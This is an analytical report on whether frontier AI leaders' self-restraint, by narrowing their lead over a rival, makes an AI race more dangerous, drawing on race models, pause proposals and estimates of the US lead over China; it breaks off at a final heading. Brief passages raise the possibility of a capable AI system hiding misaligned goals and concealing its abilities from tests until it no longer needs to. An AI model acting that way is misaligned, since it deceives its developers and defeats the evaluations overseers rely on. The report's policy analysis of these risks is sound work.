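# Does Self-Restraint That Narrows a Coalition's Lead Make an AI Race Worse?

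## What a lead is and how restraint can shrink it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and some of their employees think the work is going too fast. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" the frontier, which means holding development to a chosen speed. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. The usual objection to such plans is that other developers will keep going.

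Suppose that countries A and B have the best systems and agree to slow down. Country C, six months behind, does not sign and carries on. A year later C has caught up. A and B have had a year to make their systems safer, but they have lost the lead that would have let them take another year. In the simplest models of a race, this leaves everyone in more danger, because competitors put less into safety when a rival is close behind. Whether that is right depends on what A and B did with their year, how C reacted, and what "more danger" means.

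### Gap, raw lead and catch-up time

A and B form a coalition, a group of states or companies that accept limits on frontier AI while they are ahead. "Leader" means the same thing and fits better when a single country slows down alone. C is the follower, a rival that is behind the coalition and outside its agreement. A and B practise self-restraint when they deliberately slow or halt capability development even though they could go faster.

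People usually state a lead in months, but that number can refer to different things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pauses between two rival powers, distinguishes three quantities. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two sides' best systems. The raw lead, which Gan calls the calendar lag, is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current ability. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stood still.

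Say the coalition's best system scores 100 on some test in January and the follower's scores 88. If the coalition's own best system scored 88 the previous July, the capability gap is 12 points and the raw lead is six months. If the coalition then halts, a follower that gets much of its speed from the coalition will need more than six months to catch up. Economists call this source of speed diffusion, the flow of the leader's knowledge to the follower through publication, copying of model outputs, hiring or theft. Suppose the follower starts out gaining two points a month, 1.6 from diffusion and 0.4 from its own research. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower covers the last point or two at not much more than 0.4 a month. Under Gan's rule, by which diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about 12 months, twice the raw lead.

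These proportions are close to Gan's, which are a six-month lag, a 12-month catch-up time and 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The 81% is the share that makes the model fit those two figures, not a measured value.

The raw lead is a poor measure once a coalition has stopped. Just before the follower draws level, the coalition's system has stood at 100 for almost a year, so the follower is still almost a year behind. The raw lead has doubled even though the capability gap has almost closed. The claim that restraint shrinks a lead therefore has to be about the capability gap and the catch-up time. A coalition that halts for three months in this example gives up about five of its 12 points and has nine months of catch-up time left. If it uses those three months for safety work, it is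 spending its lead, which is often called "burning" it.

Safety effort is the time, computing power and care that a developer puts into making a system safe before building or using it. Hostility is how bad a competitor thinks the other side's victory would be. If C's government would find a victory for A and B merely unwelcome, it has little reason to skip tests to prevent one, but if it thinks their victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, it will accept almost any risk to win first.

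### What the coalition does while it slows

The year in which C catches up can be worth a lot or very little to A and B. They may stop building more capable systems and work on safety instead. This is what a pause means in Gan's model, where the findings from safety research lower the risk of every later system.

They may also stop and do nothing else. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal comes close to this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This keeps revenue coming in and ends frontier training, but leaves no chips for safety research. The group treats the rule as a stopgap and would like to add a minimum for safety work, if regulators could tell safety research from capability research. During such a pause, C closes the gap as fast as before. The coalition's stock of chips keeps growing, so it can restart at a higher speed than when it stopped,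 but with little more knowledge of how to do so safely. The pause still gives governments time to prepare, but the complaint that restraint wastes a lead applies more to it than to other forms of restraint.

A coalition may also slow down while making its work harder to copy. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and states can steal algorithms or whole models. When the leaders advance more slowly, followers have less to take. The 12 months in the example already account for this, but not for any improvement in security. If the coalition could end all copying on the day it halted, the follower would need 30 months to cover 12 points at 0.4 a month. No company has defences like that, and the AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. It concludes that if racing ahead with weak security means China gets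 the strongest systems soon after the United States does, then slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security might leave a larger lead at the levels that matter most.

Actual proposals mix these. The AI Futures Project's second option would have companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities.

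### What "worse" can mean

The prediction that a smaller lead makes a race worse conflates several outcomes. The coalition may cut its safety effort, the follower may speed up, or the total chance of a catastrophe from anybody's system may rise. Most people who worry about a lost lead care ultimately about the total chance, but arguments and experiments often address only the coalition's effort or the follower's speed, and either of these can improve while the total chance gets worse, or the reverse.

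Suppose a coalition would have tested its final system for three months. Instead it pauses, does ten months of safety research, and then, with the follower almost level, spends one month on the final tests. Its safety effort at the finish has fallen by two thirds, but its total safety effort has risen from three months to eleven, so the total risk may well be lower. The follower's speed can mislead in a similar way. If C sees its chance, doubles its spending and arrives two months sooner, but has a year of the coalition's published safety results to use, its system may be safer than the one it would otherwise have built.

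In Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement that companies use only older models for AI research both lower the probability that the leading coalition's own systems cause a catastrophe, but they raise the global probability when the follower is racing. These rules slow the leader late, when systems are most capable. This lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability, with a programme that in the model learns about safety half as fast.

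Gan's figures also include a case in which the gap vanishes and the total risk falls. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research, uses up the entire catch-up time, and the probability of catastrophe is 29%, against 80% when both sides race. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other. If both countries pause for 24 months, the probability is 7% with that assumption and 79% without it.

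### The two claims

According to one view, a large lead gives the leader time to pause when its systems become dangerous and still be ahead when it resumes. Restraint before that point uses up some of that time and leaves the leader rushed when care matters most.

According to the other view, a follower hurries largely because it fears what an unchecked leader will do, so leaders who bind themselves by an agreement give it less reason to hurry. Giving up months of their lead then does them little harm, because the follower is no longer racing as hard.

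### How large the lead is

Both views need an estimate of how much lead there is to give up. Nearly all the published figures are raw leads, and nearly all concern the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found with data to December 2025 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the American lead at roughly eight months in May 2026.

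CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen, also shows how much such figures depend on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's suite, which the agency fixed in advance and which included non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI is an agency of one of the competitors, though it did reproduce DeepSeek's own result on one of the benchmarks. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between freely downloadable models and the frontier by almost a factor of two.

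China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a very different figure in October, putting the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. That is a gap in capability, and a percentage difference in scores is a poor guide to a lead in months. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are three points apart on a set of mathematics contest problems (100% to 97%), where neither has much room left to improve, but 34 points apart on a private software engineering test.

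Much of the evidence compares open models with closed ones rather than one country with another. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's servers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index of general capability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lagged by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns against extending this result to other capabilities. It also does not settle whether open models will match the large jump that two closed American models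 made in April. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a later estimate, from October, that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China, because each country makes both kinds. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. If an American company published a stronger open model, the open-closed gap would narrow even if Chinese models had not improved. The gap would widen if Chinese companies kept their best work private, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports they are starting to do, even if China had not fallen further behind. When the best open model is Chinese and the best closed model is American, as in these cyber tests, the open-closed lag is an upper limit on China's lag on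 the same tests, since a better closed Chinese model could only shorten China's lag. These comparisons leave out systems that companies have built but not released.

The most recent direct estimates of the American lead over China are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at six to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half. It adds that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and cites an estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. The lead may be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months as the United States restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies defend themselves better against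 copying, though this is a trade journalist's projection and no one has yet measured such an increase.

There is much less evidence on catch-up time. Starting from a raw lead of four to eight months, the AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Anthropic wants more time than that and thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown how long a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

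## The argument for keeping a large lead to pay for a later pause

The people Qian spoke to in Washington wanted a longer lead before any slowdown. The argument for this is that a longer lead gives the leader more time to use once AI systems become dangerous.

The argument's first premise is that a leader can halt completely only until a rival catches up, because after that the rival decides how carefully to proceed. The second is that much safety research consists of examining particular systems. Some of the failures that worry researchers most, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only in very capable systems, which could also do much of the research themselves. If so, a month of safety work near the end of the race achieves more than a month of it now. A leader with a lead of only a few months should then save it for the final stretch, since a long halt today would use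 it up on systems that were never going to cause a catastrophe.

The argument also assumes that the follower would keep going during the pause. If both sides stopped under an agreement that each could verify, the leader could pause for as long as it liked. People who want to save the lead therefore tend to think that such an agreement is unachievable, or at least that nobody should count on one.

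### Who makes the argument, and in what words

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, made this argument two years before the current debate about pacing. A former OpenAI researcher, he expected an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. He thought the United States might have to delay for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. With a "healthy lead", which he suggested should be two years, the country could "cash in" part of the lead to do this. With a lead of two months, it would have no margin and would almost certainly race straight through.

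Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because, he argued, a country that secretly restarted its programme could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within months and gain a decisive advantage. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of weapons, so cheating could not overturn the balance. He expected a deal eventually, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he never properly considers a pause and is too pessimistic about cooperation. His pessimism does rest on little more than analogies with climate treaties and arms limits between the world wars.

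Anthropic accepts only part of this argument. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China gets the abilities of each new American model a year or two late, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules for frontier AI. Anthropic also argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the chip controls that would secure the lead. But it does not propose a pause, and American companies would keep building while governments wrote the rules. It expects the race to continue without a finish line, which fits badly with saving months of lead for a final stretch, because there would be no obvious time to use them.

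"Burn the lead" is the AI Futures Project's name for one of several lettered plans, and its letter has changed. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the group's blog, called it Plan B. The US government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the strongest AI systems it could still control, and then use the lead to have those systems do alignment research. It would also sabotage foreign projects that refused to cooperate. In Marsh's Plan C, a company rather than the government tries to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. By July 2026, according to a summary by SmarterX, Plan B meant fighting China with a US-led coalition, and Plan C meant burning the lead under strong safety regulation.

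The AI Futures Project prefers neither option. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Marsh thinks a catastrophe is far more likely under Plan B, partly because he sees no good way out of such a race. The United States might impose its will by force, hand control to AI systems it could not trust, provoke China into escalating, or end up negotiating the same deal later on worse terms.

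### When waiting beats stopping now

A small calculation, made for this report with invented numbers, shows how much the argument has to assume. Suppose the coalition could halt for six months before the follower draws level. It can halt for four months now and save two for later, or save all six. The benefit is measured in early months of safety work, with a late month worth *k* early months. Let *p* be the probability that the leader actually pauses when the time comes.

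Stopping now gives 4 for certain, plus 2*kp* from the two months in reserve. Waiting gives 6*kp*. Waiting is better when 6*kp* > 4 + 2*kp*, that is, when *kp* > 1.

Suppose a late month is worth three early ones (*k* = 3). If the leader has an even chance of pausing (*p* = 0.5), *kp* is 1.5 and waiting is better, with an expected value of 9 early months against 7. If the chance is only one in four, *kp* is 0.75 and waiting is worse, at 4.5 against 5.5. If a late month is worth ten early ones, waiting is better whenever the chance of pausing is above one in ten.

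The calculation assumes that a leader with a two-month lead is as likely to pause as one with a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner would deny this, and he has a point. If no leader would pause with only two months left, stopping now yields only the first 4, and waiting is better once *kp* exceeds two thirds.

There is reason to think that *k* is large. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubted that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He found it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times faster and truly working for their developers, could do it in a few years. On those figures, a late month is worth far more than an early one. But early safety work is what would make the AI researchers trustworthy, so a late month may be worth ten early ones only if the early work has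 already been done. The formula adds the two kinds of month, but their effects may multiply.

Kokotajlo also thinks a few months are probably not enough. He expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, perhaps with some training runs restarted using a different design. If he is right, a six-month lead is too short under either policy.

### Would the leader stop?

Aschenbrenner distrusts treaties because a few months' advantage could decide everything. If so, a leader will also hesitate to give up a few months voluntarily, which counts against his own plan for the leader to pause.

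Competition inside the coalition makes pausing harder still. The American lead over China may be eight months, but an American company that pauses has to worry about the American company a few weeks behind it. Anthropic's safety policy makes a pause depend on having a significant lead over competitors. Aschenbrenner wrote that Western companies might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety but would have to coordinate to do so. He expected them to fail and wanted a single government-led project to make the decision. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, agree that one project might reduce racing among Western developers. They are less sure about China, which might race less against a stronger leader or speed up in response. Marsh thinks that without government oversight at least one company would very probably rush ahead.

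The government in charge would also have to want to pause, and two senior U.S. officials quoted in Lawfare don't sound as if they would save a lead to use it for alignment work. Vice President Vance worried that an American pause for safety could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into military systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

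The best reply is that governments can change their minds quickly. Aschenbrenner points to early 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country while Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. But by then everyone could see full hospitals. A leader could also raise *p* by deciding in advance how long a lead is enough and what would trigger a halt. The people Qian asked had no figure for how long a lead is enough, so they can say "not yet" at any length of lead.

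### Would the leader know the moment had come?

Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the alignment measurements are ambiguous and the next system shows some warning signs, so a three-month delay seems wise. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. He gives no rule for this case but hopes a proper chain of command would handle it better than a startup.

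Kokotajlo worries that there may be no warning signs. A capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. A leader waiting for clear evidence of danger could then wait too long.

The evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development is already hard to interpret. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a new and steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. The institute wants CAISI to set thresholds in advance, along with commitments about what happens when a system crosses one. That would help resolve ambiguous evidence, but it wouldn't help if a system hid its abilities from the tests.

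In the calculation, *p* must include both the chance that the leader recognises the moment to stop and the chance that it then does so. If the leader has a 70% chance of recognising it and then a 50% chance of stopping, *p* is 0.35, and a late month must be worth nearly three early ones for waiting to be the better choice. Not knowing when systems become dangerous also counts against an early halt, because the leader may stop for four months when there is little to learn.

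### Can a lead be stored?

Unlike money in an account, a lead shrinks under Gan's rule if its owner does nothing, and a wider gap lets the follower copy faster. In the earlier example, with a gap of 12 points, copying gave the follower 1.6 of its two points a month. At a gap of 24 points, copying would give it twice as much, and the leader would have to gain 3.6 points a month to keep the gap from shrinking. Holding a larger lead would therefore mean moving faster, which brings the dangerous systems closer.

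Under the same rule, a leader that halts early regains much of the lead it loses. If the leader in that example halts for three months and then goes back to two points a month, while the follower carries on as before, about half of the five points of lead it gave up return within five months, and after a year the gap is only a point short of what it was. So part of a month given up early comes back, contrary to what the argument for saving assumes. If half of the months given up come back before the final stretch, waiting is better only when *kp* exceeds 2. A leader that halts just before the final stretch has no time to regain its lead, and the result depends on Gan's rule being roughly right.

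Governments can also change how fast a lead shrinks. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power, but only about ten times as much in use. It attributes the difference to approved chip sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese buyers, and Chinese access to American chips rented through cloud services. The tenfold advantage yields a lead of about eight months. Tighter chip controls could add "several months", and stopping distillation could add about seven more, by a US industry estimate. The institute's best case is a lead of more than two years. The current lead and the gain from stopping distillation total only 15 months, so chip controls would have to add another nine months or more, unless the two measures reinforce each other. The institute gives some reason to think they would, since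 a developer with few chips can train only small models, which gain less from copying a large one.

Such measures lengthen the lead whether the coalition plans to use it early or late. They are a reason to wait only to the extent that they take time to work.

Theft can erase a lead overnight, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. The Institute for Progress and the AI Futures Project both think that companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. The incentive to steal also grows with the model's ability. The institute expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing any system that could fully automate AI research, which is the system for which the leader would have been saving its lead. Aschenbrenner agrees, and says that without far better security the safety precautions of private companies "won't even matter".

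### What ordinary safety rules cost

Critics of AI regulation often cite the lead to oppose rules much milder than a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late-2025 blog post, tries to estimate how much such rules would reduce the lead. It considers laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish their safety policies, test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

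METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits, already do similar tests. The author guesses that their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company to repeat the work. Training the next flagship model (GPT-6, at the time) might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told the author that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. The next round of demands, for outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%. If America could train a model ten times the size of China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times the size with them.

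The post equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, the 2% equals three to six days of lead, by this report's calculation. If a tenfold advantage is worth eight months, as the Institute for Progress thinks, the 2% equals about two days.

The weakest step is the 1% estimate, which relies on private conversations and counts delay as a money cost. The guess about training costs also matters, because the same tests would take ten times the share if the model cost $2.5 billion to train. The author considers a case where ten such rules are in force and the estimate for each is ten times too low. That would double the cost of training, cut the tenfold advantage to fivefold and remove about 30% of the lead in time, which is no longer trivial. The estimate also leaves out rules on how schools, hospitals and small firms use AI, which the author thinks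 could do more damage.

Chip exports affect America's lead far more than safety rules do. The post cites an Institute for Progress projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. The author doubts that safety rules weaken America's position, because they push companies to protect their models from theft and because location checks would make smuggling harder. That part is conjecture, but the main result is fairly robust for the laws it covers. It does not extend to a halt, in which the leader gives up months outright. The argument for saving the lead therefore still stands, but it does not count against ordinary testing and disclosure rules.

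The Institute for Progress looks for something between such rules and a halt. It defines pacing as setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks and, once a developer crosses one, giving it incentives to move chips and staff to other work. That work could include serving customers, building new applications, or researching safety and society's defences. Progress with pacing might still be much faster than today's. The institute thinks a longer lead would make this shift easier to justify, which is its version of the argument for saving the lead.

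The institute is not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, and it wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that rules on American companies alone could put them behind Chinese ones. An international agreement would avoid this, but only if each side could check how the other uses its chips. Without the technology to do this, they write, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on that technology.

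## The argument that restraint by the leaders calms the race

Advocates of restraint think the follower hurries partly out of fear. If the leader visibly restrains itself, they argue, that fear weakens, and the follower may slow down even though catching up has become easier. People who argue for preserving a lead treat the follower's motives as fixed.

The argument draws on what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and all of them end up worse off, even if none meant to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, rivals would see even a purely defensive programme as a threat. They worry that American talk of a race could push China into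 a race it has not yet joined. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find much in that talk that could alarm a rival, such as a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

A frightened follower that cannot catch up might sabotage or bomb data centres instead of hurrying. Katzke and Futerman think that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, if it can hide the project, or if the rivals believe they can still win. A comfortable lead takes away that belief, so a two-year lead may not give the leader two years free from interference. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over ostensibly harmless research. They think war would be more likely if one side's systems were plainly in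 the middle of an intelligence explosion, which is when a leader that had saved its lead would be using it.

A leader's restraint can calm a follower only to the extent that the follower is racing out of fear. Companies also race for profit, and governments race for prestige or to dominate others. A slower leader also slows a follower that copies it, whether or not anyone feels safer. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives this as one reason for thinking that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If Chinese progress then slowed, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Beijing felt less threatened or had less to copy.

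### What the follower has to see

A public promise to slow down is easy to make and to break. To be reassured, the follower needs to know where the leader's chips are and whether they are training new systems or only running old ones, which inspectors can check. It needs grounds to believe that there is no hidden programme, and enough warning of a restart to respond. It also has to believe that losing to this leader would be bearable and that later governments will keep the promise, which inspectors can't verify.

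Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing so much that it threatens a state's security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than AI in general. A project to build it would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and a state could run its military systems in other buildings.

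This argument was more convincing when progress came mainly from giant training runs. AI agents that do research run on the same kinds of chips that serve customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once AI systems can automate much of AI development, an agreement has to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures.

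### When stopping is the follower's best reply

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but wants to race if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from racing, so restraint has the higher expected score when *q* is above 1/9. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

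The one-in-nine threshold comes from invented payoffs. If winning alone were worth 12 points instead of 2, racing would be the better choice at every value of *q*, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. So their case depends on a lone winner gaining little, for which they give three reasons: a rival may attack before the winner finishes, the winner may lose control of its system, and whoever controls the system at home may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. A government that believes in the prize but not in these dangers will see a prisoner's dilemma. The concentration of power might even attract the people who expect to hold it.

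Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence even if it recognizes the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers that equally bad. It would then choose to build. If it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, it would hold off. Leaders who bind themselves are trying to lower the follower's estimate of the chance that its rival will build one.

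*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, works out the conditions in more detail. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. *W* partly reflects hostility, which other race models treat separately. The model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. With little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.

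Take a follower that has a 10% chance of winning if both sides pause, and let *W* be 1. By pausing it can expect 0.10. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 33%, and it can expect 0.33 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.10 only if *C* is above roughly 3.7, that is, if a catastrophe is almost four times as bad as a safe win is good. In general, the follower answers a pause with a pause when *C* is above 5.2*WP* − 1, where *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The formulas give these thresholds:

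| Leader's chance of winning (*P*) | Follower joins a pause, *W* = 1 | Follower joins a pause, *W* = 0.7 | Leader pauses even if the follower races, *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 70% | *C* above 2.6 | *C* above 1.5 | *C* above 4.9 |
| 90% | *C* above 3.7 | *C* above 2.3 | *C* above 1.0 |

Suppose that *C* is 3 and the leader's chance of winning is 90%. At *W* = 1, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower still races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If the leader limits what it would do with its victory, so that *W* drops to 0.7, the follower pauses too because losing has become bearable.

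Restraint that narrows the lead has mixed effects in this model. With *C* still at 3, *W* at 1 and the leader's chance of winning down to 70%, the follower would rather join a pause than exploit one, since it now has more to lose. But the leader will now pause only if it expects the follower to pause too, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria.

When both states in the model pause, however, one of them still wins, but safely. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. A follower that accepted a real moratorium would give up its chance of winning. Both states in the model also attach the same cost to a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of this cost are rising, and cite expert letters, American polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023.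 None of this evidence measures how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

### Two plans that give up the lead

The most detailed plan for mutual restraint is Plan A, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In its year-by-year scenario, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under strict rules on openness.

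In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo named four principles behind the plan. One is to buy time by avoiding an intelligence explosion. Another is that companies publish nearly everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. A third is to let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier. The last is that the parties should be able to undo the progress made under the deal, so if it collapses, they would destroy the data centres built since it began.

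Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, describes its later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. Those systems spend the following years on alignment. In this account, China would agree because it shares some of the United States' worries and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is the forecasters' own reasoning about Chinese interests, and Alexander lists it among the parts of the plan they spent the most time trying to justify.

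For the United States, the same tie means losing its lead. Kokotajlo sees this as a benefit, because he does not want a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the strongest systems. Plan A therefore rejects the idea that the lead is a reserve worth protecting. Its promoters put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

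Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings, and the coalition would restrict research into better algorithms. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks, but accept it because they think racing is more dangerous.

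Both plans bring the follower inside the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not expect restraint alone to calm a follower outside it. They write that if only cautious actors stop, the others will continue, and that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted together without global enforcement, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An outsider therefore has much less to exploit if the coalition includes both countries than if it includes only the United States and its allies.

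### Reassurance or opening?

Opponents of unilateral restraint think a follower will treat it as an opening. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In Roussel and colleagues' own model, the follower does treat restraint as an opening when it is far behind, expects to get nothing if it loses, and does not fear a catastrophe enough.

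One reply is that the leader can make its restraint conditional, pausing only while it can see the follower pausing too. Katzke and Futerman note that a credible promise of this kind is enough to persuade the other player to cooperate in a trust dilemma. They doubt that any realistic promise can bind a state that believes its survival is at stake, so they rely on inspection to show each side what the other is doing. Conditional restraint also limits the damage, because a leader that resumes work after three months of pausing alone has lost only part of its catch-up time.

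Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leader take the easier step of publishing what it learns about alignment. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the leader has a reason to share such findings even with an enemy, and doing so would signal that it wants to avoid a race. But the signal is weak, because a leader determined to win would also want its rival's systems to be safe. The research would still make the follower's systems safer, which may matter more than the reassurance.

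### Hidden projects

Both the leader and a follower may agree to stop and then continue in secret. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. They therefore reject voluntary declarations and want intelligence agencies to trace chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would shorten that time, which limits how long any such agreement can be enforced.

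Katzke and Futerman worry less about cheating, because in a trust dilemma nobody gains by cheating a partner who complies. That holds only if their payoffs are right. A government that thinks winning alone would bring a large prize has a strong reason to hide chips, and it is the one inspectors most need to catch.

Open research lets a rival see what the leader is doing, but it also gives a secret project the leader's methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, while Plan A tries to slow work on algorithms but requires companies to publish it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted to ban researchers from spreading new findings, though he conceded that American secrecy would encourage other governments to invest more in AI. Another asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing learned of a far more efficient method, since each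 could then use it without the other knowing.

### If the deal collapses

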